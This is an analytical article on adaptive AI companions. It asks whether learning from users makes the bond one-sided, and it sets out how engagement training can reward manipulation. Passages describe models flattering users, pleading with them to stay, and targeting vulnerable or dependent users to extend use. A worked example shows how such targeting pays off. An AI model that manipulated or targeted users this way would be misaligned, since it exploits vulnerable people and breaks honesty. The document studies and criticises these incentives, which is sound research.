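# Adaptive AI companions: whether learning from a user makes the relationship one-sided or manipulative

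## What an adaptive companion is and where the worry began

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some firms sell products for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT is also a companion when someone uses it as one. Most companions today run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. They also adapt, meaning their behaviour towards a user changes with information about that user or with how users react. Since the 2000s, researchers have worried that a partner shaped to fit its owner has nothing of its own to give back, that the owner may come to depend on it, and that the company behind it can profit from what it knows about the owner.

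Suppose a woman tells her companion app on Monday night that her manager criticised her in front of her team. On Tuesday the app's first message asks whether the manager has apologised. Its messages are short and without capitals, like hers. When she types that she is going to bed, it replies that it was hoping she would stay a little longer.

A friend might do all of this, but in the app each piece can have a different cause. The question about the manager comes from a stored note, and the style comes from the messages she has just typed. The request to stay may have nothing to do with her. The company may have written it into the character's instructions, or trained the model on the reactions of many other people who, on average, wrote back when asked to stay. Users cannot see which of these happened. One participant quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey*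 (2026) wrote that AI "has learned me". The center's full survey report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 35% of companion users said their bot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking.

Adapting to a user has to be distinguished from relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model tries to form a bond. A model can do this with a complete stranger, since it requires no data about the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists signs such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and shows of interest in the user. The study used another model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of this behaviour, and the scores rose by about one point a year.

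Training a model to maximise engagement (how long, how often and how much people use a product) is a separate, commercial choice. Whether it produces a model that seeks bonds with users depends on what keeps people using the product. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, can occur in any of these settings, with or without stored knowledge of the user.

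### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. The most useful single figure is narrow. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship, and that 10% use them for emotional support or advice. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), surveyed 5,119 adults that February and found that about half of US adults did not use chatbots at all. Younger people rely on them more, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates.

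Some estimates are much larger. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University classes 27% of internet-using US adults as companion users, but it counts anyone who had used a language model in the previous six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, and only a fifth had turned to it when lonely. That fifth is about 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's 4%.

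Occasional use of AI for company is common, but only a small minority of adults use it regularly. In Britain, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of 2,028 adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general assistants, and 5% had used a product built for companionship. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

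### Four ways a companion adapts

The quickest adaptation happens within a single conversation. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a user who writes in slang, mentions a dog or sounds upset changes what the model is likely to produce next. The model itself doesn't change, and a new conversation starts from scratch unless the system carries information over from earlier ones.

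Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how strong this pull is in real ChatGPT transcripts, taking up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. The measure compares how often speaker B uses a kind of word, t, straight after speaker A has used it with how often B uses it in general:

Conv(B→A, t) = P(B uses t | A has just used t) − P(B uses t)

A score of zero means no echo. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 towards its users on function words such as pronouns, articles and negations, and users scored 0.035 towards ChatGPT. On common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. ChatGPT therefore echoed its users about two to three times as strongly as they echoed it. Users echoed ChatGPT roughly as much as people echoed each other in two older collections of dialogue. The echo did not grow consistently as conversations went on. The transcripts come from GPT-3.5 and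 GPT-4, which are now old models, and repeating someone's nouns is very different from repeating their opinions.

The user steers this kind of adaptation through their messages, mostly without noticing, and the developer's training determines how readily the model adjusts. The result is specific to that user, though nobody set it by hand, and it lasts only as long as the conversation.

Memory-based personalisation keeps a companion adapted to its user from one conversation to the next. The software saves past conversations, or short notes on them, and later adds some of this material to the model's input before it produces a reply. Every customer gets the same model, but the saved material fits its replies to one person, and the fit can become more exact for years. The company decides what the software saves and when it reuses a note, and the user can inspect or delete the notes only if the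 product allows it.

Adaptation is also separable from warmth. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues independently varied whether the model had access to earlier chats and how relationship-seeking its behavior was. A participant could therefore get a cold model with a full record of past conversations, or a warm one without any.

Users can adapt a companion themselves through settings and personas. Their choice of name, character or manner becomes a written instruction that the model receives before the conversation. The Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed companion users and found that 28% had given their bot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Users have more control over this kind of adaptation than any other, though the company decides which options to offer and can add instructions that users never see. Settings fit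 the companion to what a person asks for, which may differ from what that person responds to. For example, someone can tell a companion to be blunt but stay longest on the evenings when it is kind.

Training on user feedback works on a different scale, because it changes the product for everybody. In the strict sense the company alters the model itself, so that it produces more of what users reward with ratings, reactions or longer use. A lighter version leaves the model alone and filters its output. An early and unusually open account of the lighter version comes from Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, who worked on the companion app Chai. It went as follows:

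1. They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, and labelled that reply by what the user did next. Under one scheme a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. Other schemes used star ratings, or whether the user had pressed the button for a fresh reply.
2. On these labels they trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how users will react to a reply.
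3. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score.
4. They judged success by the average number of user messages in a session and by retention, the share of users who were still coming back on a given later day, typically the thirtieth.

The company controls all of this. Each user contributes one vote among millions, usually without thinking of it as a vote. The reward model takes the current conversation as input, so its choice differs from user to user, but it applies a single standard, learned from what users in general responded to. That standard is also crude, because "wrote back" covers users who were delighted, annoyed enough to argue, or felt bad about leaving. Kirk and colleagues add that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people go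 on using them for months.

One product can combine these mechanisms. A model trained on many users' reactions might learn that people tend to reply when it mentions an old problem, and the stored notes would then supply each user's own problem. The model could then ask the woman in the example about her manager because similar questions got replies from other users.

### The COMPANIONS project and the Oxford forum

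The worry is older than the language models. On 26 October 2007, computer scientists, social scientists and philosophers met at the University of Oxford to discuss artificial companions. The organiser, Yorick Wilks of the Oxford Internet Institute, also led COMPANIONS, a European Commission project to build conversational software that would stay with an owner for a long time. Peltu and Wilks (2008) wrote up the discussion the following January in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, which describes agents that learn an owner's "preferences, habits and wishes". COMPANIONS was working on two demonstrators. A Senior Companion would keep lonely old people company, adjust to their voice, needs and interests, and build a narrative of their lives. A Health and Fitness Companion would record what its owner ate and how much they exercised.

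The companions people could buy in 2007 were much cruder. They included Sony's robot dog Aibo, the Tamagotchi, and a talking doll called Primo Puel. Wilks described an elderly Japanese woman who found the doll a better remedy for loneliness than praying at her dead husband's shrine.

The participants disagreed about what a companion was, as Masthoff describes in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, a 2011 review of the book that grew out of the forum. Wilks wanted "conversationalists or confidants", the linguist Stephen Pulman thought conversation unnecessary, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected to confidants on privacy grounds. The book's loosest use of the term included devices such as Masthoff's own robot vacuum cleaner.

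There was less dispute about adaptation. Peltu and Wilks report that the most common design advice was to make companions as adjustable as possible to an owner's changing needs, and they suggest a library of options for users to choose from. The warnings came from the same meeting, where people generally accepted that companions could do a lot of practical good.

The psychologist Roddy Cowie raised what he called the "lotus eater" problem, after the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat the lotus and no longer want to go home. If a companion is too emotionally engaging, its owner may lose the motivation to deal with people, who are often less engaging. A device meant to relieve isolation would then deepen it. Peltu and Wilks also saw a risk in the companion's stored memories, since owners might come to rely on it to recall their shared experiences.

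Other warnings concerned the people behind the machine, who could use a companion to win someone's trust through deliberate deception, as a phishing email does, and open the way to "economic and emotional exploitation". The companion would not need to be sophisticated. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, called even primitive devices "cheap dates" because it takes so little to convince people that the devices are sincere.

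The most prescient example is a small one in a list of privacy issues. A supermarket might give lonely and bored customers free, simple companions that chat with them about shopping. The customers would get company, and the supermarket would get a record of what they say. The companion would not have to lie, and the only other party involved would be the supermarket that supplied it, not an outside fraudster.

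Will Lowe, another participant, argued the opposite, using an image from the same poem. He suggested that the companion may be the one tying its owner to the mast to resist temptation, for instance by making sure a patient finishes a course of antibiotics. To help in this way, it has to know the person's weaknesses. Lowe also acknowledged that a companion that always puts the long term first, or relies on outdated information about its owner, could make life poorer, and that a state or organisation with bad intentions could impose one.

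### Three claims to keep apart

The forum's worries included a dispute over whether a companion could ever return its owner's love. They contain three claims about adaptation, and any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

One worry is that adaptation makes the bond one-sided. Reciprocity requires each side to have needs and interests of its own and to respond to those of the other. In a one-sided relationship, only one party has needs, takes risks or can be changed by the other in a way that matters to it. An adaptive companion does change in response to its user, which seems to meet half of the requirement for reciprocity. People disagree about whether that change matters to the companion, and whether a companion that does all the adjusting leaves the user anything to respond to. One person surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, who did not think that AI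 got anything from the exchange, wrote, "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." Figures on users' happiness cannot settle this claim, since a one-sided bond may still be pleasant.

Whether adaptation causes dependence is an empirical question. People are dependent on a companion if they keep wanting or relying on it even when it pleases or helps them less, or when it harms other parts of their life. Missing a companion is not enough, since people miss good friends too. Evidence for the claim would have to show that people keep wanting the companion after its benefits fade, or give up sleep or time with friends to use it, and that this happens more with companions that adapt than with those that do not.

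Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through guilt or a known weakness, instead of giving reasons. Exploitation occurs when the product's owner gains by taking unfair advantage of a user's need or weakness. Neither requires adaptation. A fixed farewell line that makes every user feel guilty is manipulative even if the app holds no information about them. Adaptation could help a system target its influence, either because a stored note identifies a user's weakness or because training on millions of reactions has found the line that works. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare how a system behaves with and without information about its user, and look at which behaviour its maker rewards.

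## The argument that a companion shaped to its owner cannot reciprocate

Nobody at the Oxford forum set out the case against reciprocity from start to finish, but the participants supplied most of its parts. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. A relationship is reciprocal only if both parties have ends of their own, meaning things that matter to them whatever the other party happens to want.
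2. A companion's maker chooses its ends and fits them to its owner.
3. Ends that someone else has chosen and fitted in this way are not the companion's own.
4. A party gives something, in the sense that matters between friends, only if it could have withheld it for reasons of its own.
5. A companion therefore gives its owner nothing in that sense, and the relationship is one-sided however pleasant it is.

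Steps 1 to 3 alone imply that the relationship is one-sided. Step 4 gives the reason to care, which is that one-sidedness affects the worth of what the owner receives. Step 3 is the easiest to overlook, but it is also the most open to objection, because people's ends come from somewhere too. The argument leaves open whether a one-sided relationship is bad for the person in it, and several of the replies concern that question.

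### Whether reciprocity needs a second person

Sherry Turkle held the most demanding view of step 1. Some technologists had begun to describe people's dealings with machines as "I–Thou" relationships, the philosopher Martin Buber's term for the deepest connection between two people. Turkle thought they had misread Buber. She argued, as Peltu and Wilks report, that such a relationship requires a mutual understanding rooted in the biological life cycle, and that it cannot happen "if you think someone's there but there isn't". A program that counsels a patient about sibling rivalry, for example, has never had a mother. In Busch's interview *Q+A*, Turkle said that no engineer can build compassion, and described androids as offering "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship".

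She describes a disabled colleague whom nurses in a care home had abused. He knew that engineers were developing nursing robots, but he told her he would still rather have a human nurse, even one of his abusers, because he could connect with that person's "human narrative". He clearly wanted more from a nurse than good treatment, though others in his position might well choose the robot.

Margaret Boden similarly told the forum that it would be "tragic" to mistake falling in love with a robot for personal human love in its deepest sense. Masthoff notes that Boden also doubted companions could show real empathy.

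The reciprocity argument doesn't depend on whether companions deceive their owners. Turkle asked whether a "fundamentally deceitful interchange" could be good for anyone, and Wilks answered that companions are not meant to fool people about what they are. But even when an owner understands exactly how the program works and is not deceived, there is still no second party who needs anything.

Bill Dutton, who directed the Oxford Internet Institute, replied with two cases. A psychiatrist's attention may wander during a session that still helps the patient. A priest may be thinking of something else during confession, say something suitable, and send the penitent home comforted. Both cases convincingly show that an inattentive listener can give comfort, but neither relationship was reciprocal to begin with, since patients and penitents don't expect to hear the listener's own troubles. Dutton's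 cases therefore weaken the idea that a one-sided exchange must be worthless, but they don't refute step 1. They also depend on the listener's ability to pay attention, which a companion may lack. The penitent's trust rests partly on the fact that the priest could have listened, even though his mind wandered this time.

Family life seems to offer a better counterexample. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Code That Binds Us* that people value many relationships that are not fully reciprocal, such as the one between parent and child. A baby does little for its parents on purpose, but it has ends of its own and pursues them. The relationship is unequal but has two parties, so it meets more of step 1 than a relationship with a companion that wants nothing.

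More recent replies challenge the definition itself. Dan Weijers of the University of Waikato defends a "low-bar" account that he developed with his colleague Munn. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) argues that friendship requires mostly rewarding interactions and mutual positive intentions. He defines both by their role in behaviour, regardless of any experience behind them, so he counts some relationships with AI as friendships. In *From Interiority to Interaction*, Tamura makes a related argument about personhood, focusing on what machines already do in networks with people rather than on the consciousness they lack.

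A functional definition answers Turkle's objection about the motherless counsellor, since having had a mother is no longer a condition. It also matches how many users talk. But the low-bar account still requires *mutual* intentions, and a functional intention can belong to someone other than the system expressing it. When a dentist's software sends every patient a birthday card, the card expresses goodwill, but that goodwill is the dentist's, if anyone's. Whether a companion's kindness is like the card depends on whose ends it serves, which is the subject of steps 2 and 3.

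### Whose ends a companion has

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) wrote that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots, and "determine their goals and desires". By slaves she meant "servants you own", and she counted a digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot. She added that if a robot has no goals except those it takes from its owner, there is a rational case for regarding it as an extension of that owner. On this view the question of reciprocity hardly arises, because the robot is not a separate party to the relationship.

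Bryson argued that builders have a duty to make robots to which no owner owes anything. A robot's memory should be backed up elsewhere, its body should be mass-produced, and it should be unable to suffer, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. She suspected that people who ask for a robot "peer" really want one that will never argue, or at least "never be smug when it wins". She worried that people would waste their limited time for social relationships on robots, and thought they were already using up their drive to socialise on radio, television and games. But she conceded that over-attachment might be a net benefit for some people, since isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog.

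Her picture fits a machine that serves only its owner, but commercial companions also serve their developers. Manzini and colleagues describe the relationship between a user and an assistant as always having a third party, the developer, who can change or withdraw the product. The developer chooses what the companion is for and then fits its manner to the user, so a companion whose tone suits its owner perfectly may still be designed to prolong sessions. It is then only partly an extension of the owner. This doesn't make reciprocity any more possible, because serving two parties brings the companion no closer to having ends of its own.

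There is a more serious objection to step 3. Nobody chooses their starting desires, which come from genes, parents and schools, and people who live together keep reshaping each other, down to their jokes and bedtimes. Step 3 is false as a general claim about where ends come from, because if an end shaped from outside couldn't be one's own, human beings couldn't reciprocate either.

A narrower version of the argument survives, and Wilks's own model illustrates it. He proposed that designers model artificial companions on the Victorian lady's companion, and Peltu and Wilks list features drawn from this and other suggestions at the forum. The artificial companion should be "knowing its place", with its responses under firm control to suit its owner. It should also be "independent", which here means that it takes little effort to look after. The Victorian companion also had to fit her employer,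 and depended on her for a living. But she had sore feet, perhaps a sister she missed, and an opinion of her employer that she kept to herself. None of these came from her employer, who couldn't remove them by asking. The listed features include the companion's manner at work but nothing that she had independently of her employer.

An end belongs to someone if it persists when the other party would prefer it gone, and if they lose something when it is thwarted. A useful test is to change how a companion is fitted to its owner and see what remains. When an owner resets a companion from shy to boisterous, nothing in the product seems to lose anything. This judgement applies to present systems and could be wrong. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, argues that there is no a priori reason why emotions or intelligence must be unique to humans. Manzini and colleagues stay neutral on whether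 AI could be conscious, and restrict their analysis to systems that are not conscious.

### Evans's dilemma

David Levy, a British AI entrepreneur who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots*, thought the attraction of a robot companion was that it has no ends that could pull it away from its owner. *Wanting the impossible* (Evans, 2010) divides his position into two parts. The "greater satisfaction thesis" is that relationships with robots might satisfy people more than relationships with humans. The main reason for believing it is the "total specification argument", which holds that buyers will be able to specify a robot's features exactly as they wish.

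Levy's forecast of how people would feel has held up well. Levy (2010), in *Falling in love with a Companion*, expected significant numbers of people to fall in love with software. At the forum he also predicted that engineers would need at most twenty years to simulate the full range of human emotions. That period ends in 2027, and *Alignment Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on the moral standing of AI, already describes language models whose output mimics inner life "with unsettling fidelity". Even a critic such as Jollimore (2015), in *This Endless Space*, an essay on the film *Her*, accepts that Levy is quite possibly right about people's feelings.

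Being able to specify what a companion is like also has real appeal. Turkle described a woman who preferred Sony's robot dog to a living one because the robot wouldn't betray her or die suddenly. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who complained that people come with baggage and ego, whereas with the companion, "I'm in control, and I can do what I want."

Dylan Evans thought the total specification argument failed for certain kinds of behaviour that people want from a partner. He imagined two robots, the FREEBOT, which can reject its owner permanently, and the RELIABOT, which cannot. A buyer who wants a partner that will never leave should order the RELIABOT. But many people also want their partner to stay by choice. Only the FREEBOT can do that, and because it can choose, no one can guarantee that it will stay.

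Many people have a partner who is free to leave but never does. But no one can design a companion to be both free to leave and certain to stay, because whatever guarantees that it stays also removes its freedom. The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes the same point about commitment in an article from the Rackham Graduate School at the University of Michigan. He says a programmer can make a robot follow someone around, but commitment is a kind of choice, and people value it partly because the other person could one day leave.

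Levy could reply that some buyers don't care whether their partner chose them, and that after a bad divorce a person might find the RELIABOT's limits restful. Evans's dilemma doesn't apply to these buyers. It does refute the claim that a fully specified robot could give people everything they want, which leaves Levy with the weaker thesis that some people would be more satisfied with a robot than with anyone they are likely to meet. *Ethics of robot sex* disputes even the use of satisfaction as the standard, arguing that love at its best includes a kind of wisdom and offers more than satisfied desire.

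A manufacturer might build a RELIABOT with a small random chance of leaving, say one in a thousand each year. The owner would then face real uncertainty, but a random departure is closer to a light bulb failing than to a rejection, and the years it stayed would not be a compliment to the owner either. People want their partner to stay for a reason that has something to do with them. An adaptive companion responds to its owner in great detail, but it would have been just as devoted to anyone else who had opened the account.

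Weijers denies that the freedom to leave is essential to friendship. His example is Sartre's play *No Exit*, whose characters are stuck in a room together forever. He argues that they would be friends if they mostly enjoyed each other's company and wished each other well. That seems right, but it doesn't settle step 4. People who cannot leave a room can still withhold almost everything else, for instance by sulking, refusing to share a secret or turning to the wall. A companion that always answers warmly lacks that freedom too.

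Withholding matters for a second reason, which has to do with information. Leuenberger (2026), in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, observes that people build their picture of themselves from others' reactions: someone whose friends laugh at their jokes may conclude that they are funny. How much a laugh should count depends on a ratio:

P(laugh | the joke is funny) / P(laugh | the joke is not funny)

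If a friend laughs at nine in ten good jokes and three in ten bad ones, the ratio is 3, and the laugh is some evidence that the joke was good. A companion that laughs at nearly everything has a ratio close to 1, so its laugh is almost no evidence. Sycophancy pushes the ratio towards 1. Even someone with no interest in authenticity can accept this version of step 4, because praise that would have been given whatever the user did provides no information.

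### Whether a companion that refuses would reciprocate

An obvious remedy is to build companions that disagree, but Will Lowe had already described how hard this is to get right. Peltu and Wilks report his view that people must find a companion "distinct and independent enough" to treat its advice as a real constraint, but close enough to their own goals that the advice doesn't feel like an imposition. Owners ignore a companion that only echoes them and switch off one that is too distant.

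In *Identifying your accompanist*, Lowe (2010) describes a source of useful advice and does not promise that a companion will be an independent party. He treats whether companions are best thought of as others or as extensions of ourselves as a tactical question about which will be more effective, and says "it's going to be all about us" in either case. Masthoff summarises his chapter as saying that a companion may be a cooler-headed version of its owner. For example, a man might instruct his companion never to help him write to his former wife after midnight. If he asks at one in the morning and it declines, the resistance is his own, from earlier in the evening, though it may do him a great deal of good.

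Companies can also build in refusals. Weijers proposes that policy should require companions to be able to end a relationship, particularly when the user is abusive or too young for the service. The companion should first warn the user and try to improve their behaviour, because a sudden ending could harm a vulnerable person. He is concerned with the user's character and other people as much as with the AI, arguing that being able to abuse something that can never leave makes a person worse, and worse company for others. But he also reassures companies that they need not lose the customer, who can start again with another personalised companion, as a player restarts after dying in a computer game. The rule may be a sensible response to abuse, but it does little to restore reciprocity, since the rejected user can get a replacement the same day.

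A third source of resistance is commercial or personal tuning. Manzini and colleagues expect "frictionless" relationships if developers optimise for engagement and make assistants highly personalisable. They also worry that users will meet only as much friction as suits their comfort and preferences. That differs from the friction of dealing with someone who wants something else. A user who likes sparring can have a companion that spars, but the sparring is then a feature of the service, adjusted to the user's taste.

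The same goes for needs. The makers of the Tamagotchi designed a plastic egg that could get hungry and die, and owners looked after it. One of the book's examples, which Masthoff repeats, is that people refused to board a plane because their Tamagotchi would die. Built-in needs give the owner someone to give to, the half of reciprocity that companions otherwise lack. Bryson called this kind of product an exploitation of human empathy. Turkle watched a woman whose son had abandoned her stroke Paro, a robot seal, and tell it that it was sad and that things were hard out there. Turkle thought the woman was trying to comfort herself by comforting the seal. The woman's giving was real, but she was its only recipient.

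If a companion can refuse its owner, one way to tell whether this restores reciprocity or only imitates it is to see what happens when the owner dislikes the refusal. A friend who won't lend you money a third time keeps refusing while you sulk, and may like you less for asking. A companion's owner can change its settings, request a new reply or start over. If enough users react badly, a company that trains on their reactions will train the refusal out of the model. The companion will keep refusing only as long as users on the whole reward it or the company has some other reason to preserve the behavior, and neither depends on anything the companion has at stake.

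An imitation can still be worth having. If a companion criticises bad plans more often than good ones, its approval becomes informative again, and the ratio for its laughter rises above 1. Someone deciding whether to resign needs a sound opinion more than a reciprocal one. As with Dutton's psychiatrist, the exchange can do real good even though the other party has nothing invested in it.

If engineers built a companion with ends of its own that it minded losing, step 3 would be false, and the owner might have someone to be friends with. But the seller would be shipping a creature that buyers could customise, silence or reset against its interests. *Human-AI relationality is already here*, a post on an internet forum, warns of this opposite error, "instrumentalizing a mind" that is ready for a real exchange. Bryson advised never building such a thing. A product that people buy and adjust to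 taste therefore cannot reciprocate unless it has ends of its own, in which case fitting it to a customer begins to look like a wrong done to it.

### Lack of feeling, of independence and of risk

Critics of companions often move between three complaints. Turkle and Boden mainly mean that a companion feels nothing. Bryson and Evans object that it lacks independence, because it has no goals that could lead it to act otherwise. The third complaint is that a companion has nothing to lose in the relationship. Adaptation affects each complaint differently.

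Adapting to its owner makes a companion's appearance of feeling more convincing without affecting whether it feels anything. Primo Puel, the Japanese talking doll, had very little information about its owner, and if it felt nothing, a year of stored conversations would not have changed that. But a doll that says "I missed you" to everyone is less convincing than an app that says it missed you on the day of your driving test. Turkle's worry about deceit therefore grows with adaptation, while the lack of feeling that worried her does not change.

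Adaptation does the most damage to a companion's independence, though the damage depends on how the companion adapts. Settings let the owner remove unwelcome traits one by one. Training on users' reactions can remove a model's tendency to disagree before a given user ever uses it. Stored notes need not do such damage, and can even help a companion object. The woman whose manager criticised her might have resolved last month to stop apologising for other people's mistakes. If she asks for help with an apology tonight, a companion that kept a note of her resolution has grounds to object, while one without memory could only help her write it. Experiments can test whether models given such notes use them to disagree or to agree more smoothly.

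The companion risks nothing in the relationship, and adapting to its user doesn't change that. Manzini and colleagues observe that users can't sanction an assistant in the ordinary ways, since it has no will or emotions that anger, disappointment or lost trust could affect. For the user, adaptation lowers the everyday risks. Bryson noted that someone who does something stupid in front of a robot can delete the event from its memory, and a companion that has learned its user's sore points can avoid them. But adaptation also makes losing the companion worse, because a replacement would have to learn everything again. When the company Luka discontinued some features of its Replika companions early in 2023, users who had spent months personalising them described having lost a best friend, or a partner who had "got a lobotomy". Luka could undo that work with a product decision and, as Manzini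 and colleagues say of developers generally, with little risk of facing comparable consequences itself.

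## The argument that a learning companion has a reason to manipulate

A companion can work against its user without having goals of its own. Training can leave it with habits that raise its score, and some of these may do so by bypassing the user's judgement. Before today's chatbots, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. He wrote that such an algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to increase its reward. Ashton and Franklin (2022) took that remark as their starting point in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

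"Reason" and "incentive" are shorthand here for the effect of training. If a reply scores well because it makes people feel guilty, a model trained on those scores will produce more replies like it, even if nobody at the company wanted that and the model has nothing like a motive.

### Two ways to raise the same score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the argument a mathematical form. Slightly simplified, training on users' reactions tries to maximise

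J(π) = E[R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ)]

The policy π is the rule the model uses to pick its replies, and aₜ is the reply at step t. The user's state, θₜ, includes whatever affects how she reacts, such as her mood, beliefs and wants. R is the signal she gives, perhaps a thumbs-up, a message back or another minute in the app. The horizon, n, is the number of replies over which training adds up the signal, and E is the average over users and chance. The user's next state, θₜ₊₁, depends partly on the reply she just read.

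A model can therefore score well by giving the user what she already wants or by putting her in a state where she gives higher scores, and both count the same toward the sum. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

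No one could tell from her ratings what had happened. Ashton and Franklin point out that a system that keeps learning from its users may get good results because it has learned their preferences or because it has changed them. They cite a 2012 experiment in which researchers secretly changed people's recorded preferences, and participants often revised their views to match the false record. A companion that confidently tells its user she has never liked parties might have a similar effect, even if it is only repeating a mistaken note.

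The horizon affects which kinds of influence raise a model's total score. A model trained on single replies cannot learn a plan that takes ten replies, and it gains nothing by accepting a low score now for higher ones later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first push, which scores −100, but after his conversion each further push scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step onwards. The paper proves a general version for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed user yields a higher average score than the unchanged user ever could, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user.

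Short horizons also cause problems because they leave out delayed harms. Clickbait raises the score today but erodes trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A companion trained on a short horizon is therefore likely to learn to flatter its user and plead with them to stay. One trained on a long horizon is likely to learn either to be worth coming back to or to make its user dependent, whichever leads to more hours of use.

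Current practice seems to favour short-term signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the two user signals they kept for selecting training examples was a prediction of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In seven-day tests of new versions, the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for well-being, argues that such short-term signals favour agreement and smoothness over benefits that take longer to appear.

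Yet a series of short training runs can reward effects that take longer than any one run. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learning systems in a toy model of content recommendation. When they added an outer process that tuned how the systems learned, the systems could raise their scores by changing who their users were and what those users liked. A company runs a similar outer process if it tests its chatbots each week and builds the next one from the winner.

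### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a companion app tests replying "Please stay a little longer" to users who say goodnight. One user in ten depends on the companion, and the plea keeps these users on the app for an extra 20 minutes. The other nine find it tiresome and use the app for 5 minutes less on average.

If the companion makes this plea to everyone, the average change per user is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 minutes, so a policy that treats all users alike will drop it. If the companion makes the plea only to dependent users, the average change is 0.1 × 20 = +2 minutes, so a policy that can tell users apart will keep it for those users.

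No real system could distinguish dependent users from the others perfectly. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The average gain is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.15 minutes, even though more than half of the people who receive the plea are not dependent. The plea produces an expected gain for any user whose chance of being dependent is above 20%, since at 20% the expected gain (20 × 0.2) equals the expected loss (5 × 0.8). A clue that is two and a half times as common among dependent users as among the rest, such as writing at three in the morning, would be enough to raise a user's chance from 10% to above 20%.

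The company could change the objective to penalize harm. The table shows the average change in the score per user when the penalty for each plea to a dependent user is zero, 15 minutes or 25 minutes.

| Who receives the plea | No cost | Cost of 15 | Cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −2.5 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Dependent users only | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Users flagged by the imperfect detector | +1.15 | −0.05 | −0.85 |

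A penalty of 15 removes the plea when detection is imperfect, but the plea returns if detection improves. A penalty of 25 removes it in every row if the company notices the harm every time. If the company notices only half the time, the effective penalty is 12.5, and pleading again gains 0.15 minutes when detection is imperfect. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on how well the company measures harm compared with how well the model detects dependence.

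Most users in the example would never see the plea, so a tester posing as an ordinary customer would probably miss it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe models that learned to target vulnerable simulated users. They observe that only a policy that treats vulnerable users differently from other users can reach the maximum reward.

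Adaptation might also make the plea stronger. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that a companion that seems to need its user draws on the impulse to look after others. The paper predicts that personalisation and repeated contact will deepen attachment, so that such appeals extend use by more. In the example, both the 20 minutes and the accuracy of the targeting would increase. Researchers can test this without accepting the paper's psychology by assigning people to a personalised or an impersonal companion and comparing how long the same plea keeps them.

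### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The plea in the example looks manipulative, even though nobody decided to manipulate anyone. Whether it is manipulation depends on which definition is right. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that the possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. People who accept that the app has the incentive can still disagree about the other three.

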